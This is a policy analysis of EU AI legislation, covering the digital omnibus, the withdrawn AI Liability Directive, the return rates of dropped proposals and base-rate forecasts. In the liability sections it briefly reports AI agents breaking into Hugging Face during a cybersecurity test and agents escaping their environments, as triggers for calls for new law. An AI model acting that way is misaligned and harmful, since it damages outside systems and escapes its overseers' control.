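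By July 2026, at least five of the first ten had produced a law. In four of those five (sustainability, smaller companies, chemicals and digital rules), the first law postponed existing duties. The exception was agriculture, where the co-legislators passed changes to farm subsidies in December 2025, seven months after the proposal. On defence, the Council had agreed its position by the end of 2025, about half a year after the proposal. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Defence industry* describes this as quick.

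A package can look further advanced than it is when one of its proposals passes before the others. The digital package, "Omnibus VII", consists of two proposals made on the same day. The AI proposal is now law, but the one on data and privacy is still under negotiation.

### The data and privacy part

The data proposal would amend the GDPR, the cookie rules and the Data Act, and create a single point for reporting cyber incidents. Its most disputed change concerned the definition of personal data. Under the Commission's text, information about a person would not count as personal data for a company with no realistic means of identifying them.

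The governments rejected this almost immediately. Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* reported that their first compromise text deleted the new definition. The Council's formal position followed on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). That was 11 months after the proposal, compared with less than four months for the AI part, and no deadline was forcing the Council to hurry.

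The October position keeps the GDPR's definition and adds wording on pseudonymised data, meaning data stripped of direct identifiers, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. It also makes it easier to train AI on personal data. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the journalist Tomas Rudl criticised the position as weakening data protection while protecting trade secrets. The Irish minister Helen McEntee, whose government holds the Council presidency, said it would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

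Parliament is further from agreement than the Council. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, which scores them on privacy. Two weeks before the Council agreed, Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described Parliament's camps as still far apart. A debate on 22 October showed the same division. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba attacked the plan to ease AI training on personal data. Arba Kokalari, the Swedish conservative who co-led the AI omnibus, accused Greens and Socialists of living on a "different planet" for wanting more regulation.

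The Commission plans another digital simplification package for early 2027. It has already prepared for it with a "fitness check" of how the EU's digital laws work together. The public consultation on that check closed in March 2026, according to Niestadt. The Commission could therefore propose amending some digital laws again before Parliament and the Council have finished with the current changes.

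### Do review clauses predict amendment?

The European Parliament's research service found review clauses in about three quarters of EU acts. These clauses require the Commission to evaluate the law by a certain date and, where appropriate, propose changes, so they seem useful for predicting which laws will change.

The chance that a law with a clause is amended can be at most a third above the overall rate, because three quarters of all laws have a clause. For example, suppose 30 of every 100 laws are amended within some period. Even if all 30 are among the 75 with a clause, the rate for laws with a clause is only 40%. The absence of a clause could be more informative, but only a quarter of laws lack one.

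The dates in review clauses have not been good predictors of when laws change either. The AI Act requires its first full evaluation by August 2029, but the Commission proposed the omnibus almost four years earlier. The deforestation law has been postponed twice before its general review, due in 2028, and the medical devices regulation has been postponed twice before its evaluation, due in May 2027. The Commission reviewed the GDPR on schedule in 2020 and 2024, but proposed the new definition of personal data only in 2025, as part of its simplification drive.

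A review clause can still make an amendment easier to justify. The AI Act requires the Commission to keep the list of banned practices under review, and the omnibus cites that requirement in explaining its two new bans. But the Commission had not proposed those bans. Parliament and the Council added them in response to a scandal, which could not have been predicted from a review date.

Missed deadlines for work a law depends on, such as technical standards, are a better sign of trouble. The standards bodies had missed two deadlines by August 2025, three months before the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk duties. Forecasters can watch several new deadlines in the omnibus in the same way. The Commission must publish guidelines on AI in regulated products by 1 August 2027 and guidance on monitoring systems after sale by 2 September 2027. New safety requirements for AI in machinery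 must apply by 2 August 2028.

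## The AI Liability Directive and the return of withdrawn proposals

The AI Act lets regulators fine companies that break its rules but gives people harmed by an AI system no right to compensation. On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives on compensation. One, the revised Product Liability Directive, became law in 2024. The other, the AI Liability Directive, had not reached a committee vote when the Commission listed it for withdrawal in February 2025. Members of Parliament renewed their calls for liability rules after AI agents attacked outside systems in the summer of 2026, so it matters how often the EU revives proposals the Commission has dropped.

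### What the directive would have changed

Someone who wants compensation from a company they have no contract with usually has to prove that the company was at fault and that the fault caused the damage, though the details differ among the 27 member states. AI makes causation hard to prove because victims can't see how a system reached its result, and the company that can see it may claim trade secrecy. According to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), the proposed directive dealt only with proof and left national governments to decide who is liable and when.

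In a hypothetical case, an employer screens job applicants with an AI system that gives a qualified woman a low score. She suspects that the provider trained the system on data with too few people like her, in breach of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

Article 3 of the proposal would have helped her get evidence. She would first ask the provider for its technical documentation. If it refused, she could ask a court to order disclosure, even before suing, as long as she showed that her claim was plausible. The court could order only what was necessary and proportionate, and would have to take trade secrets into account. If the provider ignored an order after she had sued, the court would presume that it had broken the duty in question.

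Article 4 would have helped her prove causation. She would still have had to prove the provider's breach, unless the court presumed it, and to show that she lost the job because of the low score. The court would then have presumed that the breach had influenced the score, if the circumstances made that reasonably likely. The provider could have rebutted the presumption with evidence, or avoided it by showing that she had enough evidence and expertise within reach to prove that influence herself.

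The directive would have given less help to victims of systems outside the high-risk category. They would have had no right to disclosure, and the presumption would have applied only if the court thought causation was excessively difficult to prove.

The text had other weak points. "Plausible" and "excessively difficult" are vague, so courts in different countries could have read them differently. One recital excluded damage caused by a person's assessment when the AI system had only given advice. If a recruiter had rejected an applicant after reading her AI-generated score, the employer or provider could have argued that the directive didn't apply. According to Verfassungsblog, judges could have closed this gap by following an earlier Court of Justice ruling on credit scores and treating an assessment as the AI system's when the system's output had largely shaped it.

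### How the revised Product Liability Directive differs

According to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*, EU law has made producers liable for defective products since 1985. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the producer was at fault. The 2024 revision extends this liability to software, including AI systems. It covers products marketed from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules continue to cover products marketed before then.

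| | AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Revised Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who could claim | Anyone with a claim under national fault rules, companies included | Individuals only |
| Against whom | Any provider or user of an AI system who was at fault | Manufacturers, and importers or certain others if the manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Basis of liability | Fault | Defect, without fault |
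| Harm | Whatever national law compensates, which can include discrimination and financial loss | Death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data |
| Disclosure of evidence | For high-risk AI systems, even before a lawsuit | For any product, during a lawsuit |
| Presumption | That the fault influenced the AI system's output | That the product was defective, that the defect caused the damage, or both |

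The revised directive would greatly help someone injured by a faulty AI-controlled machine, but it would not help the rejected applicant, who suffered no injury and lost no property or data. Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD* lists three situations in which a court can presume a defect: the product breaks the AI Act or other EU safety rules, the technology is too complex for the victim to prove the defect, or the company fails to disclose evidence when ordered to. In complex cases, the victim must still show that a defect is likely.

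Under the revised directive, manufacturers are also liable for defects caused by their updates or by a lack of security updates, as long as the software stays under their control. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. But the directive keeps the defence that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although national law can remove this defence. Verfassungsblog considers it important for AI.

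The two proposals are useful to compare because the Commission published them on the same day and they covered closely related subjects. The product directive updated EU law that governments had accepted for almost forty years, and it passed in 25 months with minor changes. The AI proposal dealt with fault-based liability, which belonged to national civil law, where the EU had legislated only piecemeal.

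### From proposal to withdrawal

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 September 2022 | Commission proposes the directive |
| July 2024 | Commission sends an updated text that matches the AI Act |
| 19 September 2024 | Parliament's research service publishes a study on the proposal |
| October 2024 | Council publishes member states' comments |
| 5 December 2024 | Legal affairs committee debates the file |
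| 11 February 2025 | Commission lists the proposal for withdrawal |
| May 2025 | Consumer committee publishes its opinion against the proposal |
| 16 July 2025 | Commissioners approve the withdrawal |
| 6 October 2025 | Notice appears in the Official Journal |
| 3 December 2025 | Legal affairs committee decides against suing the Commission |

Parliament's legal affairs committee put Axel Voss, a German conservative, in charge of the proposal. Voss had also written Parliament's 2020 request for AI liability rules, which asked for strict liability (liability without fault) for operators of high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's tracking page, *AI liability directive*, the committee suspended work on the proposal until the AI Act had passed, so nobody was negotiating over it for most of its first two years.

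When work resumed, the study that the committee had ordered recommended replacing the directive with a broader regulation that would cover general-purpose AI and other software and combine fault-based with strict liability. Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* explains that the directive was meant to fill gaps in product liability, such as discrimination. The study's advice was unlikely to speed up a proposal that governments had barely begun to discuss.

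Members of Parliament were far from agreement. According to Stieffatre's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*, Voss argued that one set of rules would be simpler for companies than 27, but also said that if the directive could not add value, "we will consider dropping it". He planned a draft report for June 2025, a committee vote in January 2026 and a plenary vote in February 2026. Even on that timetable, Parliament would have taken more than three years to adopt a position, compared with ten months for the patents regulation.

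The consumer committee's opinion called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting it. Some of the consumer committee's members still wanted common rules on AI liability. The opinion came three months after the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal, so it can't have caused that decision, but it did weaken Parliament's case for saving the proposal.

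Voss also tried to revive the directive with Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who had helped lead the AI Act negotiations. Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI* reported that they wrote to three members of the Commission, proposing to include an updated version in the next digital simplification package. That package, the Digital Omnibus of November 2025, contained no liability rules.

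Parliament could have challenged the withdrawal in court, but Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action* reports that the committee voted against doing so. A case would probably have failed, because the Court of Justice had accepted a far more abrupt withdrawal in 2015.

### Why the Commission gave up

The Commission's official reason for withdrawing the proposal was the lack of a "foreseeable agreement". Soares reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela gave Parliament a fuller explanation in October 2026: "There was a big reluctance by the Council to take this forward". The record partly supports this. After more than two years, the governments had held only preliminary discussions in a working party and had no common position. According to Verfassungsblog, the proposal's prospects were already poor before any question of American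 pressure arose.

But Poland, which held the Council presidency in the first half of 2025, had wanted to continue work on the file, and Kroet reports that some member states resisted the withdrawal. Síkela also told Parliament that the co-legislators had not agreed. That was true, but neither had adopted a position, so negotiations had never started and the Commission was only predicting a deadlock.

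The Commission's drive to simplify EU law explains the timing better. If the Commission had wanted the directive, it could have waited for Parliament's vote in February 2026, as earlier commissions had waited for slower files. However, simplification doesn't explain why the Commission dropped this particular text, because replacing 27 sets of rules with one can also simplify the law.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, gave another reason for the withdrawal, saying that member states would have applied the directive "in different ways". Any directive carries that risk, and the usual remedy is a regulation, which the study for Parliament had already recommended. Verfassungsblog adds that the proposal offered companies little simplification, because they would still have needed lawyers in each country to advise on fault and duties of care. The withdrawal therefore hurt victims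 more than businesses.

The argument that American pressure influenced the withdrawal rests mostly on timing, as it does for the patents regulation. The Commission published its list during the Paris summit where the US vice-president, JD Vance, criticised European AI rules. It must have prepared the list before that speech, but US officials could have pressed the Commission earlier. The final list was at least nine proposals longer than the draft, and the Commission's internal papers would show whether AI liability was a late addition. A late addition would make pressure more plausible but would not prove it.

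The public evidence suggests that weak support in the Council made the directive easy to drop, and the simplification drive made the Commission willing to drop it. American pressure may have contributed, but nobody has shown that it did. The documented obstacles are also more durable than American pressure, because a new proposal would go to the same governments.

### The agent incidents and the calls for a new law

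In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, said in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that several members of Parliament saw the incidents as evidence of gaps in the law. They included Voss, Benifei and Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green.

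A written question to the Commission, E-10-2026-003743, called for the directive's revival, and the issue came up again in a plenary debate on 22 October. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split among the parties that usually support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialist group, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Van Sparrentak asked for a liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook and that parts of it were not yet in force.

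The centre-right was not fully united. Voss, who is in the same group as Kokalari, proposed an international inspection system for AI that would include liability requirements. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

Síkela answered that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability. At a summit in Dublin that month, Virkkunen had repeatedly described the AI Act as sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. Benifei objects that a fine punishes the company without compensating the victim.

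Benifei is right about the gap, but the 2022 directive would have done little to fill it in the Hugging Face case. Governments would have had two years to write it into national law, so on Parliament's timetable it could not have applied before 2028. Its disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems, and an agent in a hacking test would not normally count as one. Hugging Face could have relied on the presumption of causation only if a court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

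The revised Product Liability Directive would not help Hugging Face either, because it compensates only individuals. It also exempts a manufacturer that has not put the product on the market, which is usually the case for a model still in testing.

So the incidents support a different law from the one the Commission withdrew. It would have to cover testing and damage to businesses, and probably impose strict liability. Another study for Parliament had already recommended strict liability for high-risk AI in July 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*. Each addition would fill a gap but interfere more with national law, and the governments were reluctant because of such interference.

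### Does the Commission plan a new proposal?

When the Commission listed the directive for withdrawal, it committed only to assessing whether to make a new proposal or choose another approach, as EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* reports. The Commission's 2026 work programme contained no initiative on AI liability, according to the law firm MAAK.

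The opening paragraph of the European Commission's 2027 programme mentions "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems" alongside Russian attacks and wildfires. But the programme's competitiveness chapter, which covers AI, includes support for industrial AI, chips and computing power but no liability law.

According to Deb and McManus (2026), in *European Commission Work Programme 2027*, Annex I of the programme, which lists new initiatives, has 23 entries, down from 38 a year earlier. None of the three they highlight is a liability law, but one is a digital simplification package planned for early 2027, which will also cover copyright. A package can contain laws that its title doesn't mention, and Voss and Benifei had wanted to use an earlier one to introduce liability rules. The Commission therefore very likely plans no liability proposal for 2027. The most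 obvious doubt is whether the package will include one, which will be clear when it is published.

Parliament can formally request a proposal from the Commission, as it did in 2020. The Commission may refuse but must give its reasons. A request needs a majority of all members, or 361 of 720. The Socialists and Greens together had 189 seats at the start of the term, so they could not pass one without much of the centre or centre-right. The 2020 request led to a proposal after 23 months, but it left out the strict liability that Parliament had asked for.

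### Which withdrawn proposals came back

The table below covers 14 proposals under the ordinary legislative procedure that the Commission dropped between 2014 and 2020 because of opposition or deadlock. Each has therefore had at least six years to return. A proposal counts as dropped on the date the Commission announced that it would withdraw or replace the text, or on the date of withdrawal if the Commission made no earlier announcement.

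| Proposal | First proposed | Dropped | Proposed again | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which country handles an asylum claim | May 2016 | Sep 2020 | Same day | Wider choice of ways to help countries under pressure; law in 2024 |
| Register of entries and exits at EU borders | Feb 2013 | Apr 2016 | Same day | A simpler system; law in 2017 |
| Visa code | Apr 2014 | Oct 2017 | Mar 2018 | A narrower revision; law in 2019 |
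| Waste and recycling | Jul 2014 | Dec 2014 | Dec 2015 | Recycling target of 65% instead of 70%; law in 2018 |
| Common European sales law | Oct 2011 | Dec 2014 | Dec 2015 | Two narrower directives on consumer contracts; law in 2019 |
| Maternity leave | Oct 2008 | Jul 2015 | Apr 2017 | Leave for fathers, parents and carers; law in 2019 |
| Seeds and plants | May 2013 | Dec 2014 | Jul 2023 | Separate proposals for farm and forest plants |
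| Soil protection | Sep 2006 | Spring 2014 | Jul 2023 | Rules centred on monitoring soil; law in 2025 |
| Access to courts on environmental matters | Oct 2003 | Spring 2014 | No | – |
| Compensation for investors | Jul 2010 | Dec 2014 | No | – |
| Ground handling at airports | Dec 2011 | Dec 2014 | No | – |
| Fast border checks for registered travellers | Feb 2013 | Apr 2016 | No | – |
| Separating risky trading from large banks | Jan 2014 | Oct 2017 | No | – |
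| Touring visa for long trips | Apr 2014 | Oct 2017 | No | – |

Eight of the 14 withdrawn proposals came back (57%, with a 95% range of 29% to 82%), and seven of those eight had become law by the end of 2025. The median gap between dropping the old text and proposing the new one was 12 months. Six returned within two years, but the seeds and soil proposals took more than eight years.

Whether a case counts as a return depends partly on definition. The 2008 maternity proposal would have lengthened the minimum leave from 14 weeks to 18. The law that replaced it kept maternity leave at 14 weeks and created rights for fathers and carers instead. The common sales law would have been a set of contract rules that buyers and sellers could choose to use, but the directives that followed it were compulsory for consumer contracts. A forecast that either longer maternity leave or an optional EU contract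 law would return would have been wrong. Without these two cases, the rate falls to six in 14, or 43%.

The Commission's plans at the time of withdrawal are a better guide to whether a proposal will return than the overall rate. In the six cases that returned within two years, the Commission had a new text ready or had signalled that it would write one. In the other eight it had no firm plan. None of these returned within six years, and only the seeds and soil proposals returned later. With so few cases, that is still compatible with a true chance of up to 37% that such a proposal returns within six years, and a firm plan is easier to recognise once the Commission has carried it out. The AI Liability Directive belongs with the eight that had no firm plan, because the Commission committed only to assessing its options.

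The 14 cases are prominent, well-documented files, not a random sample from a complete list of withdrawals. The rate of return is probably too high, because withdrawn proposals that came back are easier to find, since the new proposal usually cites the old one. If the selection missed ten proposals that never came back, the true rate would be eight in 24, or 33%. Two pairs of cases, one on border checks and one on visas, each came from a single package, so the sample contains less independent evidence than its size suggests.

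A sound count would start from Palomo Hernández's list of 250 withdrawals, remove the obsolete texts and search for a successor to each of the others. It would need a fixed rule for what counts as a successor, such as a proposal that places the same central duty on the same people. It would also need to count same-day replacements separately.

One smaller group avoids the selection problem because it is complete. Since 1999, four files have died at the conciliation stage or in Parliament's vote on the conciliation text. Three came back:

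- Parliament rejected a law on company takeovers in July 2001 by a tied vote. The Commission proposed a new one in October 2002, and it passed in 2004.
- Parliament rejected a law on port services in November 2003. The Commission tried again in October 2004 and lost again in 2006. A third proposal, from 2013, became law in 2017.
- Negotiators failed to agree on a law on novel foods in March 2011. The Commission made a new proposal in December 2013, and it passed in 2015.

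The exception is a revision of the EU's working time rules, which failed in April 2009 and has not returned. Three of the four returned, which is a high rate, but in these cases both co-legislators had worked on a text for years, and most of the co-legislators wanted some kind of law. The AI Liability Directive never reached that stage.

The 2025 withdrawals are too recent to include in the base rate. The ePrivacy Regulation's cookie rules and the proposal on returning migrants have already come back in new texts, but nothing has replaced the patents regulation or the AI Liability Directive in the 17 months since the commissioners approved their withdrawal.

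The closest precedent by subject for the AI Liability Directive is a directive on harm caused by defective services, which the Commission proposed in 1990. Under it, the supplier would have had to prove that it was not at fault. Both proposals would have eased the victim's burden of proof and complemented EU law on defective products. The Commission gave up the services proposal in 1994 and has never proposed a successor.

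The common sales law is a more hopeful precedent for supporters of AI liability rules. Like those rules, it would have added EU law to national civil law, and it returned after a year because the Commission narrowed it to consumer purchases of goods and digital content. A 2025 Verfassungsblog post suggested a similar route for AI liability, with separate rules for particular sectors and uses, arguing that a single EU regime would interfere too much with national law.

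## Forecasting AI rules from base rates

The EU could take several steps on AI, such as passing a narrower AI liability law. Counts of past proposals give a starting probability for each step. A forecaster first words the question, then chooses reference classes, takes their rates, adjusts them for what is different this time, combines the probabilities of the steps that must all happen, and updates the forecast as dated events occur.

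### From a question to a probability

A forecasting question should name one event in the legislative process, the document that will prove it and a deadline, so that the answer is clear. "Will the EU pass the AI Act by May 2024?" had no single answer because "pass" could mean several events. Parliament voted for the final text on 13 March 2024, the Council approved it on 21 May, both institutions signed it on 13 June, the Official Journal published it on 12 July, and it entered into force on 1 August. The forecasts below use the date of signature.

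Two or three reference classes are usually enough, with one broad class, such as the 29 digital files, and the others closer to the file being forecast. If that file has already been pending for some time, the classes should include only past files that were still pending after the same length of time. In the liability forecast below, this rule alone lowers the starting rate from 43% to 10%.

Very small classes give rates that are too extreme, since no successes in eight cases doesn't mean the chance of success is zero. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so 0 of 8 becomes 1 of 10. The forecasts below apply it to every class with fewer than ten cases or no successes.

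Adjustments to a base rate work best on its odds. A 20% chance is odds of 0.25 (0.2 ÷ 0.8), and doubling those odds gives 0.5, or a 33% chance. Reh and colleagues' study of the Commission's withdrawal lists gives multipliers for some predictors, such as 1.8 for each extra year a file has been pending. There seem to be no published estimates of what makes the Commission propose or postpone a law, so the forecaster has to estimate multipliers for those outcomes and label them as judgements.

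The chance that several steps will all happen is the product of each step's probability, given that the earlier steps have happened. For example, governments were reluctant about AI liability in 2025. If the Commission proposes a new law anyway, something has probably changed their minds, so their earlier reluctance will be a poorer guide to whether they support it.

For some dated events, past counts can be used to work out how far to move a forecast. The Council agreed a negotiating position on all 25 digital files that became law, but on only one of the three that failed (ePrivacy). Once the Council agrees a position, a digital file's odds of failure therefore fall to a third, from 3:25 (an 11% chance) to 1:25 (4%). The 4% is rough because only three files failed.

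A listing for withdrawal should change a forecast much more. Of the 25 ordinary files the Commission listed in February 2025, only the one on airport slots was still pending a year later, and Daily Baltic reports that the Commission now intends to drop that one too.

### How earlier forecasts fared

There is little public evidence on forecasting AI rules. The clearest comes from five questions about the AI Act on Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, two sites that combine their users' forecasts. Polymarket, a large prediction market, seems to have had no market on the Act.

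| Question | Opened | Forecasters | Last forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When will the EU pass the AI Act? | Dec 2021 | 55 | 30 May 2024 | 21 May 2024 |
| Will Parliament adopt its mandate before 16 June 2023? | Jun 2023 | 33 | 62% | Yes |
| Will the Act regulate foundation models? | Oct 2023 | 92 | 99% | Yes |
| Will the Official Journal publish the Act before 25 May 2024? | Dec 2023 | 40 | 16% | No |
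| Will the Commission designate a general-purpose model as a systemic risk by the end of 2025? | Nov 2025 | 85 | 35% | None recorded |

The Brier score squares the gap between a probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The crowds' forecasts on the three yes-or-no questions with results scored 0.144, 0.000 and 0.026, an average of 0.057. The average is low partly because it uses each crowd's last forecast, made after much of the uncertainty had gone.

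The crowd's weakest forecast was on Metaculus' *Will the EU Parliament endorse a negotiating mandate for the AI Act* (2023). Parliament's committees had approved the text in May, and the plenary expected to vote at its session of 12–15 June, which it did on 14 June. Anyone who had checked the agenda and knew how rarely the plenary rejects a committee's text could have gone well above the crowd's 62%.

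On Good Judgment Open's *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published* (2023), the crowd's final forecast of 16% was on the right side of 50% but still too high. The Council approved the law only four days before the deadline, so publication in time was close to impossible. The 16% probably includes old forecasts that users never revised. Forecasters also had a useful reference class from the start, because the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act had each taken about six months from deal to signature. Negotiators agreed on the AI Act on 8 December 2023, which suggested a signature in June 2024.

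Metaculus' question *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (2023) was easier to forecast because Parliament and the Council had both adopted texts covering such models before the question opened, although three large governments later objected.

The question with the longest horizon was *When will the EU pass the AI Act?*, from Metaculus user PhilippSchoenegger (2021). The community's final forecast was nine days late, but it came when only the Council's vote remained. The community's forecasts from 2022 would be a far better test.

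The base rate can be tested on the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021. In December 2021, a forecaster could have looked at the 12 digital files in the reference class that the Commission had proposed before 2020. Ten had become law and two were still open, and the median time to adoption was about 32 months. Adding 32 months to April 2021 gives a forecast of December 2023. Negotiators reached a deal that month, and the act was signed six months later. An error of six months is respectable for a forecast made two and a half years ahead, although a single case is weak evidence.

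As worded, Metaculus' *Will the European Commission designate at least one general-purpose AI (GPAI) model* (2025) depended on a formal decision by the Commission. But the AI Act presumes that models above its computing threshold pose systemic risk, and developers must notify the Commission of such models themselves. Several models could therefore carry the extra duties that come with systemic risk without a formal decision.

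Analysts in Brussels have often been right about the direction of change, but they have mostly not given probabilities, so nobody can score their forecasts. Andrews, in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*, judged a delay to the Act more likely after ministers backed the idea in 2025. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Time is ticking to stop the clock on the EU AI Act*, expected a decision no earlier than September, and the Commission made its proposal in November.

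Warnings in spring 2026 were less useful. In late April, 12 hours of talks on the AI omnibus ended without a deal, and IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* (2026) pointed out that the original August deadline might still apply. Negotiators reached a deal eight days later. When both sides want to avoid an approaching deadline, a failed trilogue is weak evidence that the file will fail.

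One informal forecast of the Cyber Resilience Act predicted the political steps very well but missed the formal steps that followed. In July 2023 a user of Manifold Markets' *When will the EU adopt the Cyber Resilience Act?* passed on a timeline from a chat group, which put a political deal in December at the earliest and final adoption by Parliament in March or April. The deal came on 30 November, and Parliament voted on 12 March 2024. The co-legislators did not sign the law until October 2024, so anyone who treated Parliament's vote as the end of the process was seven months too early.

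Language models have even less of a record. In the simulation of Parliament's votes on four digital laws, models predicted 24 of 28 group positions correctly, but the texts were already finished. There seems to be no published test of whether models can predict if and when an EU file will pass.

### Whether past rates still hold

Most of the rates come from years before the current Commission's simplification drive and before AI agents broke into outside systems. Either change could make the rates misleading, since the simplification drive pushes toward looser AI rules and the break-ins push toward stricter ones.

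The evidence for a break is strongest in the Commission's own actions. In nine cases a digital file went through an election without a deal. The Commission withdrew the proposal in three of them, all among the four cases from 2024. If the three withdrawals had fallen at random among the nine cases, the chance of this would be 4 in 84, or about 5%. Proposals to postpone duties in an adopted law have also become more frequent. Of the 16 since 2012, ten came in the twelve years before October 2024 and six in the two years since. The Commission's 2027 programme includes another, for parts of the methane regulation.

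The Commission is still dropping digital proposals. According to Daily Baltic, it plans to drop one on access to financial data, apparently the June 2023 proposal that governments were still discussing this spring.

The incidents have also influenced officials. In Jahangir's interview, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says the Commission gained power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and about three weeks later sent companies requests for information. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen spoke about agents escaping their environments in her State of the Union address. Soares reports that Parliament's constitutional affairs committee has backed an international AI agreement inspired by nuclear non-proliferation. None of the files on patents, cookies or fisheries involved a technology that changed this much while the file was open.

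One reason to keep the old rates is that the procedure has not changed. The jump in withdrawals also fits the usual clear-out in a new Commission's first year, and the second programme already listed far fewer ordinary files. The three digital withdrawals came from a single decision, and the comparison behind the 5% figure was chosen after the withdrawals were known.

Parliament and the Council have also limited the simplification drive. Governments rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they also replaced the Commission's planned EU-wide portal for reporting cyber incidents with national ones. Fudan University (2026) observes that the two institutions have combined lighter procedures with new limits on emerging risks.

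Shocks do not reliably produce new laws either. ChatGPT's release changed the content of the AI Act, but the Act still took longer than most digital laws, and the agent incidents have not led the Commission to plan a liability law for 2027.

Both sides are partly right, but about different rates. Rates for what happens after a proposal, such as how long negotiations take and how many deals hold, depend on rules and voting thresholds that are still in place, and the AI omnibus and the data omnibus have so far roughly matched them. Rates for what the Commission chooses to propose, postpone or withdraw are less constrained by fixed rules. The first and third forecasts below depend heavily on those choices, so they need wider margins of error.

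### A new proposal on AI liability by October 2029: 18%

The question is whether, by the end of its term on 31 October 2029, the Commission will publish a proposal for a binding law with at least one article on civil liability, evidence or causation for harm caused by AI. A chapter in a larger package would count, but a recommendation or a consultation would not.

The AI Liability Directive has been gone for about 22 months without a successor, and this term ends 57 months after the announcement that it would be withdrawn. Of the 14 proposals that the Commission dropped between 2014 and 2020, six (43%) came back within 57 months, all of them by month 22. The directive is therefore comparable to the other eight, none of which came back by month 57. The correction for small classes turns 0 of 8 into 10%, or odds of 0.11.

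Two judgements then change the odds:

- **The agent incidents triple them.** They have renewed the calls in Parliament for a liability law, and none of the eight old proposals is known to have had a comparable event behind it. The multiplier stops at three because the Commission still points to the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive as its answer.
- **The 2027 programme cuts them by a third.** It has no liability initiative, and that makes a proposal unlikely in 13 of the 35 months left.

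The result is 0.11 × 3 × 0.67 = 0.22, or 18%. Other classes, with the same two adjustments, give very different answers:

| Reference class | Cases that came back | Starting rate | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped proposals still absent after 22 months | 0 of 8 | 10% | 18% |
| The same, if the list missed ten that never returned | 0 of 18 | 5% | 10% |
| All 14 dropped proposals, ignoring the months already past | 6 of 14 | 43% | 60% |
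| Files that failed in conciliation or the vote after it, ignoring the months already past | 3 of 4 | 67% | 80% |

The rates in the last two rows are too high for this question. They include proposals that the Commission replaced quickly, sometimes on the same day, and files on which both co-legislators had worked for years. Jahangir mentions scientific advisers who want stronger oversight of models that companies use internally, and the EU could provide that by amending the AI Act without touching civil law. This alternative also lowers the chance somewhat.

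The next evidence will come from the digital package planned for 2027 and the 2028 work programme, due in autumn 2027. If the Commission lists a liability initiative in that programme, the forecast should rise to about 80%. If it leaves liability out of both the package and the programme, about 8% is reasonable, though both figures are judgements.

### Adoption within 24 months, if the Commission proposes it: 20%

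Time to adoption runs from the day of the proposal until both co-legislators have signed. Of the 29 digital files, ten (34%) became law within 24 months. Only one of the eight directives among them, NIS 2, did so, which gives a rate of 20% after the correction. A liability law would probably be a directive, because it has to fit into 27 systems of civil law.

The forecast combines two routes by which a proposal could come about. Their shares are judgements.

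| Route | Share | Chance of adoption in 24 months | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious incident makes governments ask for a law | 40% | 34% | 14% |
| The Commission proposes without clear support in the Council | 60% | 11% | 7% |
| Total | 100% | | 20% |

The route with government support uses the rate for all digital files, since laws pass faster in a crisis. The other route starts from the 20% rate for directives and halves the odds, from 0.25 to 0.125, because the Council was reluctant last time. Halving the odds is again a judgement.

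Changing the starting class for the route without support moves the total:

- The 21 digital regulations, nine of which passed within 24 months (43%), raise it to 30%.
- Digital files proposed in the 18 months before a European election raise it to 24%. Only one of five, on platforms and business users, passed within 24 months. Given the 2027 programme, a liability proposal would most likely arrive in 2028 or 2029, so this class fits the calendar better than any other.
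- All EU directives proposed after May 2004, of which about 60% passed within two years, raise it to 40%. They include many that nobody disputed.

The chance that the Commission proposes a liability law this term and the co-legislators adopt it within 24 months is 18% of 20%, or about 4%.

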